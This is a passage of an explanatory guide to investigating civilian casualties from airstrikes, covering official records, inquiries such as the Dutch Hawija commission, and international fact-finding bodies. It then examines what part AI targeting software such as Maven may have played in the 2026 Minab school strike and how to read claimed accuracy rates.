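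Some of the worst errors began with people seeing what they expected to see. In Ramadi in November 2015, American forces bombed a building after watching a man drag something heavy into it. Reviewers later concluded that the object was a child. In July 2016, near the Syrian village of Tokhar, special operations forces believed they had hit three Islamic State staging areas and killed 85 fighters. The military later accepted that up to 24 civilians might have died among them. The Times investigated on the ground and put the toll at more than 120 villagers.

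The military reported that mistaken identity played a part in only 4 percent of cases. Times reporters visited more than 100 casualty sites and found that it was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents there. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured at the sites. The sites were not a random sample of the files, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a reviewer who sees only the video that misled the crew will probably make the same mistake, which would lead the military to undercount these cases.

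Investigators rarely followed up. They visited the site of a strike in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. No file contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and the military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. In January 2022, a month after the first articles, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the department to draw up its plan for reducing civilian harm. The articles were not the only reason, since the RAND study and the Kabul drone strike had also put pressure on him.

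These files have gaps that no lawsuit could have filled, because the law gives access only to existing records. The files cover only incidents that came to the military's attention. They are also unlikely to show whether AI was involved, since Airwars found no American assessment that examined the technology used to choose a target.

The same law has done much less to open the CIA's files. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the agency for records on drone strikes, and the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. An appeals court rejected that answer in March 2013 because officials had already discussed the strikes in public. But in 2016 the court allowed the agency to withhold the records themselves. The ACLU had forced the CIA to admit that it had records, but had learned almost nothing about individual strikes. The case shows why requesters should collect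 officials' public statements first, since each one makes it harder for an agency to claim that the whole subject is secret.

### A rule that a president can revoke

A reporting rule makes publication routine, so outsiders do not have to sue for the records. President Obama signed an executive order establishing such a rule on 1 July 2016, the day the government released its first totals for the drone war. According to the American Society of International Law, the order required yearly figures for strikes outside areas of active hostilities and for the combatants and non-combatants they killed. It also required agencies to review incidents involving civilian casualties and to acknowledge responsibility for them.

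The government published figures for 2016 in January 2017, the day before Obama left office. They listed 53 strikes, 431 to 441 dead combatants and one dead non-combatant. The Trump administration published nothing for 2017, although the figures were due by 1 May 2018. In March 2019 President Trump revoked the reporting requirement, which the White House called superfluous, and left the rest of the order in place.

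The White House was partly right, because Congress already required the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties, which is more detailed than the order's totals. But that report doesn't cover the CIA, so the revocation ended the only regular public count that included the agency's strikes.

The order was weak even before Trump revoked it. Like most executive orders, it stated that it created no rights enforceable in court, so nobody could sue when the government didn't publish the 2017 figures. A president can also end such a rule at will. The order still had some value, because figures already released remain available after an administration stops publishing new ones. Researchers still use the totals for 2009 to 2015 to test official claims.

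A law is harder to remove. When the Pentagon wanted to eliminate its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, it had to ask Congress to repeal the law that requires it. But reports required by law can still be late, as the one on Yemen was.

Inspectors general can obtain more than either kind of rule allows, because they can demand records from inside a department. But the Defense Secretary may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, provided he tells Congress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

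### The Dutch commission on Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The blast devastated the surrounding district. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) puts the civilian toll at 70 or more. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the town, puts it at 85 or more. The Dutch defence ministry kept its role secret, and journalists took four years to prove it.

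The defence minister then set up a commission by order on 26 November 2020, following a motion in parliament. According to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2025), the commission's two tasks were to establish how the strike came to kill civilians and to draw lessons. Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, led it. The report of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) lists its methods as research in archives and open sources, briefings, and interviews in the Netherlands and abroad. Unlike a full Dutch parliamentary inquiry, the commission could not put witnesses under oath.

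The commission found in its January 2025 report that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and nobody who could verify what the Americans gave them. The Dutch officer with the power to veto the strike had no military lawyer with him. The Five Eyes, a group made up of the United States and its closest intelligence partners, chose and developed the coalition's targets, then passed them to other countries to bomb. Dutch planners had foreseen this problem in late 2014 and written doctrine to deal with it, but nothing changed in practice.

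Reporting failed as well. The morning after the strike, the Dutch detachment commander had to state on a form whether he suspected civilian harm. He ticked "no" because he had seen no "hard evidence", so the procedures that would have led to disclosure never started. Meanwhile, the Americans were beginning a review in which they would find civilian harm "plausible". The commission also concluded that senior officials had withheld important information and that the cabinet had misinformed parliament for years, according to PAX's two articles on the case (the second is *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*).

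The hardest evidence for any Dutch inquiry to get was the intelligence that other countries held. Just Security notes that partners outside the Five Eyes lacked full access to it even after a strike. Wells (2025) explains in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* that under the usual rule, called originator control, a state that receives intelligence from another doesn't pass it on or publish it without the sender's permission. A Dutch official could therefore have an American document and be unable to release it.

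Members of parliament had trouble finding out what documents existed. In a December 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member complained that the minister had first denied that there was an American "closure report". After a radio programme heard that there was one, the minister replied, by the member's account, that the case was closed and had a final report, but that this was not a closure report. Requests for records should therefore describe what a document would contain instead of relying on its title.

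Two months after the commission reported, the defence minister announced that staff had found, at a military base, a video of Hawija filmed the morning after the strike. The military had said that someone recorded over it the next day because it showed nothing important. In fact, it showed an industrial area "completely wiped out" and badly damaged homes around it. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija kept its main conclusion about poor intelligence and knowingly accepted risks, but sharpened others. It called for the video to be made public and for hearings under oath. A second committee investigated the video's disappearance and wrote the *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)*. The Tweede Kamer's record, *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, shows that Parliament was still debating the addendum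 more than eleven years after the strike.

The commission had four years and access to the archives, but nobody gave it the best Dutch video of the damage. The power to question the custodians under oath might have helped, though it would not have revealed a file that everyone honestly believed was gone. Investigators who are told that a recording no longer exists should ask who deleted it, when, and where the copies went.

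The Dutch government apologised in March 2025 and accepted all the recommendations. It now plans to ask its usual military partners, before joining a coalition, for a letter of intent on how they report civilian casualties. Letters that also covered access to target files after a strike would address the main gap that Hawija exposed.

### Britain's single civilian death

Britain flew in the same coalition and, as CIPS reported, still says it has evidence of killing only one civilian. That civilian rode a motorbike into the target area in eastern Syria on 26 March 2018, just as a British drone fired at three fighters.

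British aircraft released more than 4,000 bombs and missiles in that war. Dutch F-16s used their weapons a little over 2,100 times, and one of those attacks killed at least 70 civilians. This comparison doesn't prove that any particular British strike killed civilians, since one disaster may account for most of the Dutch deaths. But the British claim is about the evidence the ministry has, and aerial video is poor evidence of deaths inside buildings. The Dutch form also stated that there was no suspicion of civilian harm. The accepted case fits this pattern, because the victim was in the open, where a camera could see him.

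Anyone who wants the British files can request them under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If the ministry refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. For ordinary military records, the tribunal can weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm to defence or national security, and it can overrule the ministry. The exemption is absolute for information that came from or relates to the special forces or the intelligence agencies, so the tribunal cannot weigh the public interest in disclosing it. A tribunal can therefore order the release of records of a Royal Air Force strike unless special forces or intelligence agencies supplied the target, which may often have been the case.

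A public inquiry with statutory powers can see material that a requester can't. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, which is examining allegations about raids by British special forces, can order people to produce documents and give evidence, and it hears secret evidence in closed sessions. It commissioned a former chief constable to review the military police investigation of those allegations. He concluded that the investigation was poorly led and short of resources, according to the inquiry's press release, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*. He made no finding on whether any killing was unlawful. No inquiry with such powers has examined Britain's air war against Islamic State.

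### What international investigators can compel

International bodies usually have less power over a military's files than a national court does. Wells notes that armed forces classify almost everything they collect, and that in most circumstances no law requires them to share it with criminal investigators. The main exception is the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, where prosecutors relied on hundreds of tons of German documents that the Allies had been able to capture because they occupied the whole country.

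The UN fact-finding mission on Iran has no such advantage. The UN Human Rights Council created it on 24 November 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protests (OHCHR, 2025). In January 2026 the council extended it for two years and asked for an urgent inquiry into a new crackdown (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). A 2025 resolution had given the mission a broader task, covering "recent and ongoing serious human rights violations", and the mission has treated foreign airstrikes on Iran as part of its work.

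A UN fact-finding mission can ask governments for records but can't make them answer. By March 2025, Iran had replied to 5 of the 36 requests from the mission investigating it, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) states that a year later Iran had replied to 12 of 44, and that none of the replies contained the underlying records the mission had asked for. It adds that Iran had never let the investigators into the country and had made a written threat against the mission's members.

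A UN hiring freeze also kept the mission at or below 60 percent of its planned staff, and at around 20 percent for several months. For five months it had no interpreter between English and Persian.

Attacking governments have been no more helpful. By March 2026, Israel had not answered a request sent in October 2025. The Center for Human Rights in Iran reported that the mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed a war crime by bombing Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, killing about 80 people. The United States ignored three letters, according to the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Other coverage also reports that Washington did not respond but doesn't confirm the number of letters.

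The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and weapons analysis for its September 2026 report, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article on the activist site YAC News that quotes the report at length. The mission applied the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, which is common among UN investigators. The standard is met, roughly, when reliable information would lead a prudent person to believe that something happened. Unlike a criminal court, investigators don't have to exclude every innocent explanation.

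That standard is easier to meet for some facts than for others. At the Minab school, the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Direct hits on the middle of the school are good evidence that someone aimed at it. The mission also found that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. That finding depends on what the planners knew, and the proof would be in target files the mission never saw. The US government could challenge the finding by publishing its own investigation, but the Associated Press noted that it had not done so. The mission asked for independent investigations of all parties, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

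Other international bodies differ both in how sure they must be and in what they can demand.

| Body | Standard of proof | Power to obtain strike records |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission on Iran | Reasonable grounds to believe | None |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | Clear and convincing evidence | None |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Publishes few findings | None, though militaries may share information in confidence |
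| International Criminal Court | Reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant; beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Member states must cooperate, with exceptions for national security |
| International Court of Justice | Varies with the gravity of the claim | Can call for documents and formally note a refusal |

In Afghanistan the UN mission counted a civilian casualty as verified only if it had at least three different and independent types of source, such as a victim, a witness and a doctor. This guarded against counting a death because several newspapers had repeated the same rumour, but it left out deaths in places where investigators could find only one or two types. The mission shared its findings with the NATO-led forces and discussed cases with them, so each side learned which incidents the other disputed.

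Those exchanges could not resolve disagreements about the law. After American aircraft bombed alleged drug laboratories in western Afghanistan in May 2019, the UN mission verified 30 civilian deaths. The American command replied that the dead were Taliban members and lawful targets. The UN did not accept that working in a drug laboratory made someone a fighter, and more video would not have settled that disagreement.

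The Red Cross gains access to armed forces by promising not to publish what it learns. It raises suspected violations with them privately and goes public only in exceptional cases. International criminal courts have accepted that they can't force its staff to testify, because armed forces would otherwise stop talking to it. Confidential talks may protect civilians, but they give outsiders nothing to check. A government's claim that the Red Cross has seen its procedures is therefore not independent verification unless the Red Cross publicly confirms it.

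The International Criminal Court can usually prosecute individuals only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the 2026 war, but its own officials might then face prosecution too. Even where the court has jurisdiction, its prosecutor has to choose which cases to pursue. In 2021 the prosecutor set aside alleged American crimes in Afghanistan to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources.

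The court's rules also let a member state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its national security, and require the state to get the sender's consent before disclosing intelligence it received in confidence. The Netherlands is a member and hosts the court, but it could not give the judges the American target file for Hawija without American consent.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, considered who was responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that when a state's exclusive control of its territory keeps the other side from getting direct proof, the other side may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A lawyer could argue that the same should apply when a military has sole control of the strike logs. But in the same case Britain refused to produce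 its own naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to hold the refusal against it.

### Reading a redacted or leaked file

Leaks avoid all of these procedures, but the person responsible can be severely punished. In 2021 an American judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter secret documents about drone strikes. Journalists who publish such files should remove hidden data that could identify the source, such as the name of the user who printed the document.

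Someone has chosen what to include in both leaked and officially released files. The source behind the Drone Papers chose what to copy, and the Pentagon decided what to black out before it gave the Times its files. Suppose a source leaks 20 strike reports out of 200, and 15 of the 20, or 75 percent, describe attacks on the wrong person. Among all 200, the share could be anything from 7.5 percent, if the other 180 strikes all hit the right person, to 97.5 percent, if none of them did. The leak proves there were at least 15 errors, but it can't establish the error rate unless the source took the files at random or took all of them.

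A reader should then list what is missing. Page numbers, lists of attachments and references to other documents show what the complete file contained. If an assessment relies on a video that is not attached, the reader can request the video next. In American releases, each blacked-out passage normally carries a code for the legal reason, so a reader can tell a classified detail from a private name. Two officials may black out different parts of the same document, so it is worth comparing copies released to different people.

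Investigators have to check what remains against outside evidence. They can use satellite images to check the date and place of a strike, and hospital records to check the toll. A leaked document is more likely to be authentic if it contains details that became public only later. An authentic document can still be wrong. The Haymaker records, for example, labeled every dead person an enemy. Admissions that damage the military are usually more reliable than labels that make it look good. For example, the CIA's own records included a civilian death that contradicted Brennan.

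Readers should also prefer the document to news stories about it. In its story on the UN mission's September report, Reuters first wrote that the United States had acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the Minab school. Reuters later changed this to say that the school was close to a naval complex, according to the correction notice on Al-Monitor's copy of the story, but uncorrected copies remained online. Anyone relying on those would have looked for an intelligence failure that the mission had not described.

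Companies also leave documents, including contract notices, tenders, patents and reports to investors. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, the program's main software platform. A notice like this lists the supplier, price and completion date. A tender may also state how accurate the government wanted the software to be. But the test results are usually secret, and American law lets agencies withhold a company's trade secrets. Marketing material needs the most caution, because the company chose the example and probably left out the failures.

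## Finding out what part an AI system played in a strike

A contract notice can prove that a military bought an AI targeting system, and officials sometimes confirm that they used one in a campaign. Neither fact shows what the software did in a particular strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A checker can therefore assume that Maven played some part in nearly any of those strikes. But "supported" could mean that the software picked the target, or only that an officer used it to view the target on a map.

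*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, so that hours or days of work take minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare the fuel and munitions that each attack would need. It also takes in document summaries written by large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

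### Five ways that software can contribute

| What the software does | Record that would show it | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the target | A nomination by the system, with its time, inputs and score, older than any human entry for the site | An attack on a place with no known military history |
| Ranks the target | The target list before and after the software sorted it | An attack on a minor site very early in a campaign |
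| Carries forward old data | The date and origin of each fact in the target file | A building that changed its use years before the strike |
| Fails to flag a change | The data available to the system, and a rerun of the same version on that data | Recent satellite images or websites that show the change |
| Raises the pace, so that people check less | Time spent on each target and the share rejected, with and without the software | Many strikes within hours, and several similar mistakes |

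The clues in the right-hand column are weak because each can be explained without AI. For example, an informant may have pointed out a place with no known military history, and people kept out-of-date target files long before machine learning. But software does play a part if it copies old data into a new recommendation and the reviewer can't see how old the data is.

A failure to flag a change is harder to prove because a log has no entry for an alert that never appeared. Investigators would have to save the software version and its inputs, run the software again, and find out whether anyone had set it up to look for changes.

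The log of a single strike can't show how the pace of review affected decisions. Suppose that before an AI system was introduced, reviewers spent 30 minutes on each target and rejected 10 percent, and that afterwards they spent five minutes and rejected 1 percent. The reviewers may have become careless, or the system may have nominated targets more accurately. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the accepted targets to find out which.

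### How outsiders identified the attacker at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had 264 students, according to Iran's education ministry. Airwars (2026) has collected accounts from survivors and relatives. The war had just begun, and staff were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. One mother got the call at 11:08 and sent her husband, who reached the school at about 11:20, as a missile struck. He and their nine-year-old daughter died. Most witnesses describe a second missile soon after the first. It hit a prayer room where teachers had taken children to shelter.

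Over about ten days, evidence emerged against President Trump's claim that Iran had probably hit the school. On 7 March Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions, which made a stray missile unlikely. The next day the open-source investigations group Bellingcat geolocated a video from Iran's Mehr News. It shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) naval base beside the school, with smoke already rising from the school's direction. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Experts at the Open Source Munitions Portal, which Airwars helps to run, also identified fragments photographed at the school as parts of a Tomahawk.

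Each piece of evidence has a gap. The video shows a hit on the base, not the school, and someone could have carried the fragments over from the base next door. But for an Iranian missile to be the cause, it would have had to hit the school during an American attack on the base, and Reuters found at least six other damaged buildings in the compound.

Evidence from inside the US government also suggests that the US struck Minab. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military inquiry had preliminarily found the US responsible. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry appeared to point to the American military. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that only Minab "correlated with a US strike" and that the other 38 incidents in the press report "did not involve US munitions". His statement implies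 that American munitions hit Minab, but he would not accept responsibility, so Airwars still grades the incident as "fair" instead of "confirmed". The attribution is much firmer than at Lamerd, where CENTCOM denies any strike.

### Four death tolls

| Toll | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | Iranian government, by early March | An early total that many news reports repeated |
| 168 | Iranian state media | Another early total |
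| 156 | Prosecutor of Minab County, reported on 9 April | 120 students, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
| 157–168 | Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 people identified by name: 123 children, 29 women and 5 men |

The prosecutor gave 156 as the final count, replacing 168. The new figure is more credible than the earlier ones, partly because an Iranian official had no obvious reason to lower the toll of an American attack. The early counts were also hard to get right. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests.

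Airwars' minimum is one higher than the prosecutor's toll, but the two lists differ in more than one entry. Both include 29 women. Airwars has three more children than the prosecutor but leaves out the fetus. It also leaves out the driver because it could not find his name.

Two of those children may be listed twice. The list includes both Amir-Ghasem Zaeri and Amir Ghasemzaei, each seven years old, and both Amirali Jadavi and Amir Ali Jadavi. If each pair is one boy, the minimum falls to 155. That equals the prosecutor's total if the fetus is excluded, although the lists would still differ by one child and the driver. An older paragraph on the same page gives a minimum of 152, which a reader could copy by mistake.

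The figure of 168 has also changed meaning between outlets. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a toll of 182 people, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Nobody has published a list with nearly that many children, so someone probably mistook the total of 168 deaths for the number of children. Despite these differences, every count puts the number of children killed at roughly 120 or more.

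### The school and the old target file

The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and Al Jazeera found that it had been clearly separate for at least ten years. Reuters found coloured walls visible from space by 2018, playground markings, a school website with dozens of photographs, and an entry in a local business directory. Cooper nevertheless described it in May as a school "that is an active IRGC base".

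Officers at CENTCOM set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times report on how the data stayed out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

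That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported long-standing problems in 2020.

The old images can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least three years, and the coloured walls were also visible. An analyst looking for signs of a school could have found them in such an image, and in 2019 one analyst noticed that the site had changed. The larger failure was that nobody added what the images showed to the target file.

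Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found recklessness. Neither conclusion depends on whether AI was used, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether an officer or a program retrieves the file. The mission had no American strike records, so it could not establish what the software had done.

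### What people have said about the AI

| Date in 2026 | Who said it | Explanation of the strike | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Officials speaking to The New York Times | Outdated target data | Probably not the cause |
| 18 March | Former officers and people familiar with the campaign, speaking to Semafor | Analysts missed changes and public information | None, and AI might have caught the mistake |
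| June | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A human makes the final decision | He did not know what role, if any, Claude had |
| July | Three sources speaking to CNN | People ignored alerts about old intelligence | Software gave a warning |
| 18 September | Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg | A series of preventable failures | People relied on it too much |
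| September | Palantir | None given | No evidence that its software was at fault |

The early accounts mostly cleared the AI of blame. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays this view from officials, as reported by The New York Times. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target, but it draws attention to Maven and its old data.

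In the news site Semafor, Albergotti gives the fullest case for human error. His sources said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed naval base would have been on a target list that the United States has built up over decades and CENTCOM maintains. Military lawyers check that list, and people would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images. The sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this.

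His sources were describing how such strikes normally work, which is weaker evidence than a record of this one. Klare's account of officials relying on Maven to identify top-priority targets also fits poorly with the claim that AI was mainly used for moving targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Albergotti that people might rely too much on machine outputs and cut human review short. Bloomberg's sources later described something very similar.

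According to the CNN report described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

Bloomberg's report has the closest link to an official inquiry. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a string of failures and adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The Pentagon has not released the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether "overreliance" is a formal finding or a summary by some of the officials involved. The word could also mean anything from accepting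 a target that Maven suggested to trusting a label on its map.

Statements from Palantir and Anthropic leave most of this open. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if people trusted Maven too much, because the software could have displayed an old record exactly as designed. Palantir also has a commercial reason to deny fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports Amodei's remarks. If he really didn't know, Anthropic could not tell from its own information how the military had used its model, so his remarks are not evidence for or against Claude's involvement.

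### Which accounts can be true together

Nearly everyone who has described the cause accepts that the intelligence was out of date. "Humans were to blame" and "people relied too much on AI" can both be true, because relying too much on software is a human error. For example, an officer could have accepted an outdated record because it appeared in a modern program that was usually right.

The reports of alerts and of overreliance could both be true, even though people who ignore a program's warnings are trusting it too little. Staff may have accepted what the software showed about the target but dismissed its reminders that the information was old. People often click through alerts that appear too frequently. The alerts may also have come from a different program, since "target-development platform" doesn't necessarily mean Maven.

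Some parts of the accounts conflict. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If CNN's sources are right, the platform had given them a reason. He also blames analysts for either missing the change or failing to add it to the database. The 2019 note supports the second explanation, since it indicates that at least one analyst noticed the change.

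It is also uncertain whether Maven proposed the site. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The similar numbers make it plausible that the Minab base was among the suggestions, but the forces may have struck many targets that Maven never suggested. Even if Maven recommended the base, it may only have retrieved a target that people had listed years earlier.

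### Would the strike have happened without the software?

The part an AI system played in a strike depends on what else would have been different without it. If CENTCOM had attacked the same list of targets at the same times but planned everything by hand, it would probably still have hit the school, because the school was on the site of a real naval base, its entry in the database was wrong, and the analyst's note was in a tool that planners didn't see.

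It is less clear what would have happened if planning by hand had slowed the campaign. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. If a slower staff could have struck only 300 that day, it would still have attacked a base near the top of the list but not one near the bottom. The staff might also have checked each target more thoroughly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly "to maximize operational efficiency", which they do by generating as many potential targets as possible.

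Pace is a weaker explanation for the first morning of a war than for later days, because planners can prepare the opening attacks in advance. The Decoder reports that military doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored alerts for "expediency", they still felt short of time, though perhaps not because of the software.

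The hour of the strike mattered as much as the choice of target. Many parents said they had heard about the school's closure half an hour or less before the attack. One teacher phoned families herself and got 14 of her 22 students collected in time, but she died with the other eight. A strike that afternoon would probably have destroyed a nearly empty building. If Maven's ranking moved the base into the first round of attacks, the software could have contributed to the children's deaths even though people chose the target and made the original mistake. No published account describes how the planners set the time.

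The strike can also be compared with a hypothetical one planned with better use of software. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to review. At Minab, such a check might well have found the school's website or business listing. Albergotti's sources also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is a reasonable argument for adding the check, but it concerns a tool that CENTCOM may not have used, so it can't show that the tools CENTCOM did use were harmless.

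On present evidence, outdated records and poor checking by people were probably necessary causes of the strike. Maven probably displayed or passed on the bad record, given how widely CENTCOM used it. There is much less evidence that the software chose the school as a target. It may have changed the timing of the strike or made reviewers less careful.

### The log entries that would decide it

| Log entry | What it would settle |
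|---|---|
| When the building entered the target list, and who or what put it there | An entry older than Maven would mean that the software did not find the target |
| The base's place in the first day's list before and after any ranking by software | Whether software moved the attack into school hours |
| The dates that reviewers could see beside the images and intelligence | Whether Maven hid the age of the data or displayed it |
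| Alerts about old intelligence, with the user and reason for each dismissal | Whether people ignored warnings about this target, and whether they dismissed nearly all alerts |
| Requests for target vetting or image comparison | Whether anyone asked for the available checks |
| Text about the site that Claude received and produced | Whether a language model had any part |

The Pentagon could release most of these entries without helping an enemy, since the base's location is public and the United States has already attacked it.

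It has released nothing so far. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth asking about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to the CNN report in Egypt Independent, but an official said further work was needed because the failures went back years. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was still in progress and nearing its end. He may have meant the further work, but lawmakers could not have known from his answer that his command had already received findings.

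The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

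Publishing the report on the Minab strike might not establish what part AI played. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the investigators seem to have looked at the software's role, but they could have concluded from interviews alone that people relied too much on Maven. Readers should therefore check whether the investigators saved and examined the software's logs, and whether they tested the same version of Maven on the data it had on the morning of the strike.

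## Testing a claimed accuracy rate

With full logs from Minab, a checker could see how one strike went wrong, but would need an error rate to know how often the same system makes mistakes. People who quote such a rate often don't say what it is a percentage of. "90 percent accurate" could mean that a system finds 90 percent of the fighters, that 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters, or that it gives the right answer for 90 percent of everyone it scores. The same system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

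### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. It flags 90 percent of the fighters and mistakenly flags 2 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Others | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| Total | 37,600 | 962,400 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real targets:

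recall = 18,000 ÷ 20,000 = 90%

precision = 18,000 ÷ 37,600 = 48%

overall accuracy = (18,000 + 960,400) ÷ 1,000,000 = 97.8%

The system is 97.8 percent accurate overall, yet 52 percent of the people it flags as fighters are not fighters. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because software that flagged nobody would score 98 percent.

Precision is low because only 2 percent of the population are real targets, a share called the base rate. Other people outnumber fighters 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. The same software would have a precision of 92 percent if 200,000 of the million people were fighters, but only 8 percent if 2,000 were. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and others could truthfully report a precision of 98 percent.

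The result also depends on the threshold for counting someone as a target. Software of this kind often gives each person a score, and an officer decides how high the score must be. The table shows how the example might change with different thresholds.

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12,000 | 980 | 92% |
| Middle | 15,000 | 4,900 | 75% |
| Loose | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |

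Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 6,000 fighters and 18,620 other people, so about three in four of the added names are wrong. A precision figure therefore applies only to the setting where it was measured.

The most important measure depends on the task. When software proposes people to attack, precision comes first because a false alarm can kill a civilian. For the Palantir tool that looks for civilians near a proposed target, the dangerous mistake is missing a family that is there, so a checker should ask for its recall. The checker should also ask for the settings behind that figure, because two headquarters that chose different distances and lists could get different results.

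### Lavender's reported 90 percent

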